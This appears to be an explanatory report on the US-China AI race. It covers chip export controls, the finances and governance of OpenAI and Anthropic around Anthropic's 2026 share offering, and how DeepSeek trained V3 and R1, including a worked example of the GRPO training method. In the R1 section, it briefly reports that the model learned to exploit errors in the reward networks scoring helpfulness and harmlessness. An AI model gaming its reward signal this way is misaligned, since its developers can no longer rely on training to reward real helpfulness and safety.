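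Huawei had only a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, according to the Chinese broker Everbright Securities, but that was roughly double its share two years earlier. The Swiss bank UBS expects Chinese makers' combined share of the country's supply to rise from 40% in 2025 to nearly 90% in 2028.

The UBS forecast is of market share, so it could come true whether or not China escapes the controls. Suppose that China acquired 100 units of computing power in 2025, 40 from domestic makers and 60 from abroad. If domestic output doubled to 80 and foreign supply fell to 9, domestic makers would have 90% of the market, but China would be getting less new computing power than before. If foreign supply stayed at 60, domestic makers would have to produce 540 units, 13.5 times as much as in 2025, to reach 90%, which would mean that China had escaped the controls.

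### The dispute over their effect

Supporters of the controls argue that a lack of chips holds Chinese laboratories back and that China has kept up where the rules had gaps. The recent evidence favours them. Martin Lau, the president of Tencent, admitted to analysts that training of the company's Hunyuan models would slow down and updates would come later. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said that his company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years. Tom's Hardware cites a Reuters report that Z.ai had postponed releases because it had less access to advanced chips, and a Bloomberg report of unused computing capacity in Asian data centres. Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese customers had rushed for foreign capacity before the rule came out, which they would have had little reason to do if they could easily have switched to other chips.

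Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claims that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group trained their latest models on Blackwell chips, which no company may export to China. If he is right, these models show how much good chips help and are little evidence of what China can do without them. However, he published the claim on X, and working for OpenAI doesn't let a researcher see inside a Chinese company's data centres.

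The reported delays also came when existing data centres still had almost three months to apply for licences, so the first effects probably came from operators who stopped renting out capacity as a precaution and from customers who expected to lose access. A company may also blame Washington for a delay that had other causes. Tencent's statement is more credible than most because telling investors that a product will be late can hurt the share price.

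Critics reply that the shortage of chips pushed Chinese laboratories to use compute more efficiently. DeepSeek has trained strong models with a fraction of the compute its American competitors use, and it is now adapting its software to Huawei's chips, which makes it less dependent on Nvidia. The shortage may also have led laboratories to release open weights, since a laboratory with too few chips to serve millions of users can publish its model and let others run it on their own chips. Nvidia lobbied against the November rule, arguing that limits on remote access would backfire on the United States, though it also stood to lose sales.

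Under the controls, the lag has averaged only about a third of what it was for GPT-3, which fits the critics' view but doesn't show that the controls had no effect. During the same years, investors put far more money into Chinese AI because of ChatGPT's success, and Chinese laboratories could learn from published research. Without the controls, the lag might have been shorter still.

The argument from efficiency has a similar weakness. When DeepSeek publishes a method that halves the compute needed for a given result, American companies can use it too, and they have about 16 times as much compute to apply it to. Efficiency helps China catch up only to the extent that its laboratories keep their methods secret, adopt them sooner or gain more from them than American companies do.

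China's policy of making its own chips also predates the controls. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* traces it to 2014, when the Chinese government set the goal of leading the world in every part of the semiconductor supply chain by 2030. But the controls gave Chinese AI companies that would have preferred Nvidia's chips a strong reason to buy Huawei's and help improve the software for them. The H200 episode weakens the case for the opposite policy, selling chips to China to keep it dependent, because Beijing turned away most of the chips the United States offered.

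Part of the disagreement is about timing. Controls can hurt in 2027 and still lose their force by 2030 if Chinese factories catch up, which is roughly what Hindustan Times expects. The difference between one year and four matters to anyone who thinks AI will soon help develop its successors, and much less to someone who expects a contest over decades.

A comparison between Chinese companies would help to separate the two views. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stocks of Nvidia chips and get priority for the best domestic ones, while Moonshot, Z.ai, MiniMax and DeepSeek have much less to fall back on. If chips are decisive, the second group should lose ground to the first after February 2027, in models whose training began under the new rule, but if ingenuity can replace chips, the order should change little. The smaller companies are unprofitable and need new models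 to attract investors, so a slowdown caused by a fall in funding could be mistaken for an effect of the chip rules. The evidence for such an effect would be stronger if the companies that had rented the most chips abroad slowed down the most.

The most useful long-term indicators are CXMT's yield of working HBM and SMIC's total output. If CXMT still discards four fifths of its memory in 2028, domestic makers could reach the 90% share that UBS forecasts and China could still be short of compute. A third test would be to compare the performance of Chinese and American models trained with the same amount of compute, since Chinese laboratories must have become more efficient than their rivals if the critics are right. Outsiders can only estimate this, because OpenAI keeps its compute figures secret.

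## Money, computing contracts and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic

American laboratories have some 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones, partly because they found people to pay for it. A company at the frontier depends on a cycle in which a stronger model attracts customers and investors, their money pays for chips and researchers, and the researchers use the chips to train the next model. This cycle has to be fast. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in a recent quarter. A company that released nothing for half a year would be taking a large risk, even if customers left the older models only because something newer was available.

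### OpenAI's growth and its change of form

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT's launch, it announced a much larger investment, reportedly of 10 billion dollars. Its total commitment came to about 13 billion. OpenAI spent much of the money on Microsoft's cloud, where it trained and ran its models. By October 2025 ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, according to Altman.

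OpenAI's revenue figures are mostly run rates, which usually means the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. Weber and Renbarger (2025), in *Frontier Model Competition Is Wide Open as Anthropic Closes the Gap*, put OpenAI's run rate at 5.5 billion dollars at the end of 2024 and cited outside estimates of 15 to 20 billion for the end of 2025. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, wrote in January 2026 that the run rate had risen from 2 billion in 2023 to 6 billion in 2024 and over 20 billion in 2025. The company's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to 0.6 to about 1.9 gigawatts over the same years, so yearly revenue stayed at roughly 10 billion dollars per gigawatt. Friar presented this as evidence that compute brings in revenue. Higher revenue can also lead to more compute, since a company with more customers has to rent more chips to serve them.

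OpenAI's old corporate form had become an obstacle by then. Investors had valued the company at $300 billion in March 2025, and later private share sales implied a value of $500 billion. But Weber and Renbarger noted that much depended on OpenAI's conversion into a more ordinary business. In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint the directors. Microsoft got about 27%, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

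In November 2025 Altman put OpenAI's compute commitments at about 1.4 trillion dollars over eight years. That averages 175 billion a year, while the company's annual revenue run rate was 20 billion. Three months later CNBC, citing an unnamed source, reported that OpenAI was telling investors to expect about 600 billion by 2030. Outsiders cannot check how much of either sum is binding. OpenAI plans to delay its stock market listing until 2027, so it has not had to publish the kind of accounts that Anthropic has published.

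### Anthropic's turn to coding

Amazon and Google became Anthropic's main investors after the collapse of FTX. Amazon invested 8 billion dollars in 2023 and 2024, and Google about 3 billion by early 2025. Both also supply Anthropic with chips and resell Claude to their cloud customers.

ChatGPT dominated the consumer market, so Anthropic sold mainly to businesses, and programming became its strongest field. In February 2025 it introduced Claude Code, which reads a software project, changes the files and runs the tests. Coding suits the cycle unusually well because passing or failing tests gives reinforcement learning a clear score, and because long coding tasks use many tokens and business customers pay by the token. Anthropic's own engineers also benefit. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, the company reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its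 codebase in September 2026, although this figure doesn't measure how much faster the research went.

Anthropic's run rate was about 1 billion dollars at the start of 2025, and the company projected a run rate of 9 billion for the end of the year. Its revenue for 2025 was 4.6 billion. The projection and the revenue are consistent because the year-end run rate is based only on the last month of a fast-growing year, while revenue covers all twelve months.

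Anthropic also depended on two customers for nearly a quarter of its revenue in 2025, according to a draft prospectus cited in Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. By September 2026, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 in a year, up from about 950 a year earlier, so losing one large customer should now matter less.

### The accounts of October and November 2026

On 26 October 2026 Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public and disclosed its finances. American rules require such a filing to include audited accounts for full years. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the figures for 2026 are unaudited. Anthropic is still legally liable for them in a way that it isn't for a run rate given to a journalist.

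| Billions of dollars | 2025 | January to June 2026 | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.6 | 16.3 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 7.3 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
| Operating result | more than −8 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Net result | −41.9 | −80.7 | −23.3 |

Anthropic spent $1.59 on compute for every dollar of revenue in 2025 and 58 cents in the third quarter of 2026. This drop is the best evidence that the cycle can pay for itself. In the second quarter, Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million.

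Anthropic's net losses are mostly an accounting effect. The company raised much of its money through convertible notes, which are loans that the investor can exchange for shares. If an investor lends 100 dollars and the shares promised in return triple in value, the company records a loss of 200 dollars even though it has paid nothing out. Losses of this kind made up 94.3 billion of the 104 billion dollars Anthropic lost in the first nine months of 2026, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

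### Where the cycle can break

A company's growth can slow when its models fall behind on quality. Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter of 2026 but only 47% in the third, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a period in which customers disliked several Claude releases and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. At the end of October, Anthropic gave a revenue run rate of about 81 billion dollars, 10 billion more than a month earlier, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Nvidia, Microsoft i Google stawiają na Anthropica. Nadchodzi gigantyczny debiut na giełdzie*. That increase of 14% in a month compounds to about 48% a quarter, close to the third-quarter rate.

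Falling prices can break the cycle even for a company with the best model. OpenAI cut prices fivefold in July 2026, Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, and Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. Lower prices and discounts cost Anthropic about 600 million dollars of revenue between the second and third quarters. On the developer platform Vercel, open models handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still took nearly two thirds of the spending. Customers there apparently give routine work to cheap models and pay more for hard tasks. This protects Anthropic's income as long as Claude stays clearly better at those tasks.

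Companies also need time to turn money into compute. By the end of September Anthropic had raised 141 billion dollars since its founding and still held 132 billion, but it had too few chips. In the third quarter it spent 5 billion dollars, roughly half of its compute bill, on compute rented at short notice, which it says costs significantly more than compute under its long contracts. These rentals and 2 billion dollars of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations pushed the company back into an operating loss.

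### Long contracts and the share offering

Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth 895.4 billion dollars, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. About 70 billion falls due within a year and 447.5 billion by the end of 2030. The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that the total leaves out 150 to 175 billion in possible payments under contracts without fixed amounts. Earlier press figures of 417, 450 and 807 billion used different definitions or older contracts, so the rise to 895.4 billion isn't all new spending.

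The share offering helped cover these promises. Anthropic priced its shares at 83 dollars on 18 November, and the company and existing shareholders sold about 980 million of them. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the sale raised 81.3 billion dollars, of which about 79.4 billion went to the company. AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia, TSMC and Micron agreed to buy another 26 billion dollars' worth privately. Most of them sell Anthropic chips or computing services, or make the chips it uses, so part of their money will return to them as sales. The base offering was the largest ever, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), although SpaceX raised slightly more in June if its extra shares are included.

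With the proceeds, Anthropic has about 237 billion dollars available. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level of 67.8 billion a year, the company would take in another 288 billion by the end of 2030, for a total of 525 billion. After paying 447.5 billion for compute, it would have 78 billion left for salaries and everything else over more than four years. Those other expenses came to 15.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, though Anthropic paid part of that in shares. If revenue fell by a third, the company would have only 429 billion, less than its compute commitments through 2030. Anthropic could therefore get through a few years of stagnation, but after a lasting decline it would have to raise more money or renegotiate. A further 448 billion for compute falls due after 2030.

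Some of the suppliers are also rivals. Anthropic has committed about 121 billion dollars to Google, which makes Gemini, and up to 120.5 billion by 2029 to SpaceXAI, which makes Grok. Once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, Anthropic will owe it about 3.1 billion dollars a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is more than half of Anthropic's monthly revenue at the third-quarter rate. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that cloud providers could favour their own models in pricing or access to computing capacity. Google and Amazon have good reason not to do so, since each held Anthropic shares worth more than 100 billion dollars at the offer price. But these ties also mean that one company's failure would hurt the others. The International Monetary Fund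 fears that if AI earns less than expected, share prices could fall just as debts become harder to repay and promised revenue fails to arrive.

### What Anthropic tells investors about safety

Amodei has long argued that safety helps sell models. He said in December 2025 that businesses want models they can control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). Anthropic concedes in its prospectus, where leaving out a known risk can lead to lawsuits, that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". It also warns that AI-assisted research may advance its models too fast for its safety work to keep up.

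David Hsu, who teaches at the Wharton School, says in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that Anthropic wants investors to fund a race towards more autonomous AI even though it admits that its models' abilities could grow faster than their safeguards. thezvi concludes more harshly that Anthropic's main plan is to have AI improve AI, that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails, and that it plays down both the danger and what it would give up for safety. Others were struck by how much the company admits. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* notes that its risk factors fill 93 pages, compared with 38 for SpaceX. The length proves little either way, because a long list of warnings protects a company in court whatever it does afterwards.

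On the first day of trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to make models safe and added, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Whether he can keep that promise depends partly on who can overrule him.

### The trust and the founders' share

Anthropic has separated ownership from control in two ways. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to be independent and have no financial interest in the company, can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Through a company called Founder LLC, the seven co-founders hold a single share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. An investor who bought every share on the market therefore could not replace any director. Each founder has one vote on how to use the founders' share, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic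 IPO*.

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must also weigh profit against its public purpose and the interests of the people it affects. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines that purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. This duty protects directors who turn down profit for the sake of safety, but it does less to make them do so, because Delaware law lets only shareholders sue to enforce it, not the people a dangerous model might harm.

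The trust has less power than its four seats suggest. thezvi points out that the founders can overrule it with the support of the employees, who get special voting shares. He also thinks it looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, with no particular focus on AI safety. Until enough founders leave, the arrangement mainly protects their judgement. The founders held about 1.7 billion shares in September, counting some options, worth roughly 141 billion dollars at the offer price. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal interest in the share price but not their interest in the company's success. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights* reports Anthropic's warning that the interests of the trust and the founders may differ from those of other shareholders.

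Anthropic also faces financial pressure that doesn't come through shareholder votes. It pays its staff partly in shares, so a fall in the share price makes it easier for rivals to hire them away. If Anthropic delays a model, it still has to keep paying for computing under its contracts, and customers can leave immediately. Neither the trust nor the founders' share protects the company from these pressures.

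Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) expected that some investors might pay less for a company with a public mission. But the shares closed their first day at just over 97 dollars, 17% above the offer price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The price does not show whether investors accepted that safety could cost them money or did not expect Anthropic to let that happen.

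### How much China spends

Chinese laboratories run the same cycle with much less money. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined. Both Chinese companies listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, raising about 1.2 billion dollars between them. Anthropic's offering raised nearly 70 times as much. The compute figures exaggerate the difference in research, because a company with more customers needs more chips to serve them. MiniMax and Zhipu also have far less money than Alibaba or ByteDance.

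Stanford's AI Index counts 285.9 billion dollars of private AI investment in the United States in 2025 and 12.4 billion in China, a ratio of 23 to 1. These figures cover money that investors put into private companies, so they leave out much of what China spends, such as the profits Alibaba uses to build data centres. In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about 53 billion dollars, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years. That is nearly 18 billion dollars a year, more than Stanford's total for all of China. Chinese state funds also invest in AI companies, and a hedge fund run by DeepSeek's founder paid for its early work.

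Stanford's method also misses some American spending, especially on the data centres that Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta pay for themselves. A full count would raise both countries' totals and still leave the United States far ahead, though by an unknown factor. Alibaba and Tencent could easily have afforded more chips but could not get enough, so the export controls may themselves have discouraged some investment.

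### Researchers

The American lead also depends on people from China. MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, studied researchers who had papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and used the country of their first degree as a stand-in for where they came from. In 2022, 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had a first degree from China and 37% had one from the United States. The sample includes universities, so it doesn't give the proportions at OpenAI or Anthropic, which publish only part of their work.

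Most leading Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions stay. Matt Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, followed 100 of them who worked at such institutions in 2019, and 87 still did in 2025. If the other 13 left at a steady rate, only about 2% left each year. The study can't show whether young researchers still come. MacroPolo found that the share of top researchers working in China rose from 11% in 2019 to 28% in 2022, while the American share fell from 59% to 42%. China can thus gain ground by keeping more of its own graduates, even if hardly anyone leaves the United States.

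Pay is one reason for researchers to stay at American laboratories. Altman said in June 2025 that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of 100 million dollars. In early 2025 DeepSeek advertised for researchers at up to about 1.5 million yuan a year, roughly 210,000 dollars. A rare bonus and an advertised salary aren't comparable, but American companies can clearly afford to pay more. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and yearly revenue of more than 6.6 million dollars per employee. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so the chip controls probably make American laboratories more attractive too.

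The few researchers who return to China can matter a great deal. Yang Zhilin earned his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University before he founded Moonshot. Wu Yonghui left Google in 2025 to lead research on ByteDance's Seed models, and Yao Shunyu went from OpenAI to Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist that December. They brought experience that published papers don't contain. But DeepSeek built its models with few such people. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, studied in China, and Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that more than half of the researchers behind its main papers had never studied or worked outside the country.

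## DeepSeek-R1: a Chinese laboratory catches up with a reasoning model, 2025

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek published R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and competitive programming. OpenAI had shown the first version of o1 only four months earlier. Most of DeepSeek's researchers had never worked outside China. The company released R1's weights and described how it had trained the model. Within a week investors were selling American technology shares, and many people in Washington thought the American lead was over.

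### What OpenAI revealed about o1

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students. GPT-4o, which had no special training in step-by-step reasoning, solved 12%. o1's accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI trained it with more reinforcement learning and as it was given more time to think. Developers therefore had two new ways, besides pre-training, to improve models by using more compute.

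OpenAI did not disclose the size of o1, the problems it was trained on or the details of the training method. It also hid the intermediate steps from users and showed them a summary, partly to protect its competitive advantage. Rivals could copy much less from this announcement than from the GPT-3 paper, but they learned that reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning works, which is valuable to a laboratory that can afford few failed experiments.

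### The base model

DeepSeek built R1 on V3, which it had released in December 2024. V3 is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token. As *Assembly of Experts* (2025) explains, some experts process every token, while a router picks 8 of the other 256 for each token. The router scores each expert for the token, and V3 combines the outputs of the chosen eight in proportion to their scores.

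Training V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens took 6 × 37 × 10⁹ × 14.8 × 10¹² ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the 6*ND* rule, where *N* is the number of active parameters. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed about 18 times as much compute.

A router can send most tokens to a few experts, leaving the chips that hold the others idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use to the training objective, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes another method, which adds a number to each expert's score, lowering it when the expert is overloaded and raising it when the expert is underused. This number affects only which experts the router picks, not how much their outputs count.

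DeepSeek also reduced the memory that attention needs. To write a new token, a transformer uses two lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every earlier token. V3 instead stores a short compressed list and reconstructs the keys and values from it. It stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, compared with 32,768 for ordinary attention of the same width. This particularly helps reasoning models, whose answers can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

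DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, chips with slower links that Nvidia had made for China under the first export controls. It did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers and scheduled the work so that chips exchanged data while calculating, which kept the slower links from adding much time to training.

### One step of GRPO

DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason. DeepSeek had introduced the method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1. The model answers the same question several times, and GRPO compares the answers.

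Suppose that the model gets a mathematics problem whose solution is 12, and that its four attempts end in 12, 15, 9 and 10. A simple program checks the results and gives the first attempt a reward of 1 and the others 0. GRPO then calculates an advantage for each attempt:

*A* = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so the correct attempt has an advantage of 1.732 and each wrong one −0.577. Next, the algorithm adjusts the parameters to increase

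*J* = average of (*ρ* × *A*),

where *ρ* is the probability of an attempt under the adjusted model divided by its probability under the old one. Before the adjustment every *ρ* is 1 and *J* is 0. If the adjustment makes the correct attempt 10% more likely and the wrong ones 10% less likely, then

*J* = (1.1 × 1.732 − 3 × 0.9 × 0.577) / 4 ≈ 0.087.

Two more terms keep the model from changing too abruptly. *J* stops rising once *ρ* passes a fixed limit, and the algorithm subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference copy of the model. With DeepSeek's settings, the penalty in this example would be about five millionths, so it matters only when many small changes add up.

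If three of the four attempts had been right, the single wrong one would have had an advantage of −1.732, since the rarer outcome always counts for more. The model learns nothing when all four are right or all four are wrong, so it has to be trained on questions that it answers correctly only some of the time. The program also does not score the reasoning, so a correct answer that contains a useless detour makes the detour more likely too. Only a large number of attempts averages this out.

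The usual method at the time, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network, about as large as the model, to predict the final reward from an unfinished answer. That is difficult when the model may reverse its reasoning halfway through. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeek-R1* that, after careful tuning, PPO came close to GRPO on a mathematics test. GRPO's main advantage is therefore that it needs no second network, which saves memory and computation and so suits a laboratory with few chips.

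### From R1-Zero to R1

DeepSeek first trained a model called R1-Zero by applying GRPO directly to V3's base model, without showing it any examples of good reasoning. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 questions. After 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts, its accuracy on the 2024 AIME had risen from 15.6% to 77.9%.

R1-Zero's answers became much longer during training, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as frequent. Guo and colleagues say this reasoning emerged by itself, which is largely right, since nobody had rewarded the model for checking its work. But one sudden jump in accuracy and length came when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer. R1-Zero also started from V3, which had learned from web pages containing many answers written by OpenAI's models.

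R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. For R1, DeepSeek began again from the base model with a few thousand readable examples, then used GRPO with an added reward for staying in one language. It collected about 600,000 correct solutions from the resulting model, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded answers that other networks judged helpful and harmless. DeepSeek used those rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps, because with longer training the model learned to exploit those networks' mistakes.

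The method's main limitation is that it relies on results a program can check. It works well for mathematics and code, but much less well for essays. DeepSeek had barely applied it to larger software projects, where each check takes a long time.

### What 5.6 million dollars paid for

The famous cost figure belongs to V3. Pre-training took 2,664,000 hours on H800 chips, preparing the model for longer texts took 119,000 and post-training 5,000. At an assumed rent of 2 dollars an hour, that makes

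2,788,000 × 2 = 5.576 million dollars.

The work would have taken about 57 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 H800s. OpenAI's final training run for GPT-3 probably cost about as much but used a tenth of the compute.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the sum leaves out earlier research and test runs. It also leaves out salaries, and because it is a notional rent, it doesn't show what DeepSeek paid for its hardware. At 30,000 dollars each, 2,048 chips would cost 61 million dollars. In January 2025 the analysis firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund behind it had about 50,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation and had spent more than a billion dollars on servers. DeepSeek has not confirmed these estimates, but a company that designs new architectures clearly needs far more than one training run.

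The 5.6 million dollars also exclude R1's training. DeepSeek disclosed that cost in September 2025, when the journal Nature published the R1 paper. R1-Zero took 101,000 chip-hours, the fine-tuning examples 5,000 and R1 itself 41,000, for a total of 147,000 hours or 294,000 dollars. Some news reports presented this as the full price of R1, but it leaves out the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on. The final runs for both cost about 5.9 million dollars together, excluding experiments such as DeepSeek's trials with a smaller model on A100 chips.

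### How close R1 came to o1

The table gives the percentage scores that Guo and colleagues report. The column for V3 shows roughly how much the training in reasoning added.

| Test | V3 | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 39.2 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 90.2 | 97.3 | 96.4 |
| Codeforces (programming contests, share of human entrants beaten) | 58.7 | 96.3 | 96.6 |
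| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 42.0 | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 59.1 | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| Aider (changes to code in several languages) | 49.6 | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9 | 30.1 | 47.0 |

R1 led o1 on AIME by less than a fifth of one problem, so the two models were level on that test. o1 was clearly better at science and far better at recalling facts, a skill that reinforcement learning on mathematics can hardly teach. DeepSeek could not easily use o1 from mainland China and took its scores from OpenAI's reports, so the two companies may not have tested under identical conditions. Four days after its release, R1 shared first place with o1 and a Google model in the Arena leaderboard's style-corrected ranking.

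Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) puts R1's training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and o1's at 4 × 10²⁵. The tenfold difference is much less certain than the benchmark scores, because the o1 figure is a "speculative guesstimate" based on the assumptions that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used relatively little compute for the reasoning stage.

### Why it looked like the end of the lead

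On 27 January 2025 Nvidia lost about 590 billion dollars in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company until then. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, puts the fall in American technology shares at a trillion dollars. DeepSeek's app had just passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Investors reasoned that if a model as good as OpenAI's could be built for a few million dollars, the technology companies would not need the chips they had planned to buy.

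On 21 January, one day after R1 came out, Donald Trump presented Stargate, a plan by OpenAI and its partners to spend up to 500 billion dollars on data centres. He later called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry, and the investor Marc Andreessen compared R1 to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite of 1957. R1 seemed to refute the assumptions that only enormous spending could produce a frontier model and that export controls would keep China from building one.

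The cost figure that alarmed investors had been public for a month by then, so new information about costs can't explain the timing. A free app that showed its model's reasoning, which OpenAI hid in its own models, probably impressed people more than a table in a technical report. The fear about chips turned out to be wrong, at least for the next year and a half. Nvidia became the first company worth 4 trillion dollars in July 2025, as customers responded to cheaper reasoning by using more of it.

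### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei responded at the end of January with an essay on DeepSeek and export controls. He argued that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls by about a factor of four each year, and that DeepSeek's costs were roughly in line with this trend. Anthropic had trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet nine to twelve months before the essay, for "a few $10M's". Amodei described V3 as close to American models seven to ten months older, though about a factor of two behind them.

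Amodei's conclusion depends on what Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost to train, which Anthropic has not published. If it cost 30 million dollars, eight and a half months of progress, the middle of Amodei's range, would bring that down to 30 / 4^(8.5/12) ≈ 11.2 million. Halving this for the weaker model gives 5.6 million, the same as DeepSeek's figure. If Claude cost 60 million, the same calculation gives 11.2 million, and DeepSeek did considerably better than the trend.

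Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, made this objection soon afterwards. He also complained that Amodei relied on unpublished tests to rank V3 below the American models. Both men had a commercial interest in the dispute, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Hugging Face benefits from open ones.

Amodei's explanation for R1 itself has held up better. He said that reinforcement learning for reasoning was so new that a small amount brought large gains, so for a short time several companies could produce good reasoning models. DeepSeek's later figures fit this, since R1's own training took only about 5% as many chip-hours as V3's. Developers have since shifted compute to post-training, and this stage now takes far more of it.

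Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, still sees R1 as a "structural refutation" of the idea that high training costs protect the leading companies. He compares a cost of under 6 million dollars with Amodei's 2024 forecast of 5 to 10 billion for a frontier training run in 2025 or 2026. The comparison doesn't work because the 6 million covers V3's final training run, and because Amodei was forecasting the cost of future frontier models, while R1 matched a level OpenAI had already reached. Grogan is right that DeepSeek's techniques were available to anyone who read its reports, but the American companies could read them too.

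### Can ideas make up for a tenfold shortage?

Anson Ho of Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether any method helps a laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute more than it helps the rival.

Scarcity might make a laboratory more inventive, and Ho counts GRPO and V3's compressed attention as evidence. A company with huge training runs also loses more when a risky idea fails. But testing ideas takes compute, and laboratories spend most of their compute on experiments. Some inventions, including the transformer, save a larger share of compute in larger training runs. Rich companies can also pay researchers more. Ho estimates that junior researchers earn about 350,000 dollars a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and 100,000 to 200,000 at DeepSeek. Modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google.

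Copying can be fast once someone has shown that a thing is possible. A small academic team built a system close to AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months and before DeepMind had published the details. Ho has heard, only by word of mouth, that Anthropic reproduced o1's method about two weeks after the announcement. But even a laboratory that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for a training run, while the leader kept improving its own models. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on their final runs, so they still have to do research even when they copy. American laboratories can also copy DeepSeek more easily than it can copy them.

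Ho thinks training on a stronger model's outputs helps followers more than either inventing or copying, though probably not by a factor of ten. He concludes that laboratories with a tenth of the compute probably can't compete at the frontier. He admits that his evidence is limited and that another breakthrough like reasoning models could prove him wrong.

The size of the lag gives a rough check. If the leaders' training compute grows fourfold a year and better methods cut the compute needed by another factor of four, effective compute grows sixteenfold a year. A follower with equally good methods and a tenth of the compute would be log 10 / log 16 ≈ 0.83 years, or ten months, behind. The average Chinese lag of seven months corresponds to a fivefold disadvantage. On these assumptions, Chinese laboratories have made up about half of a tenfold shortage of compute, which is close to Ho's view.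 The growth rates are approximate, and the real difference in compute varies between companies.

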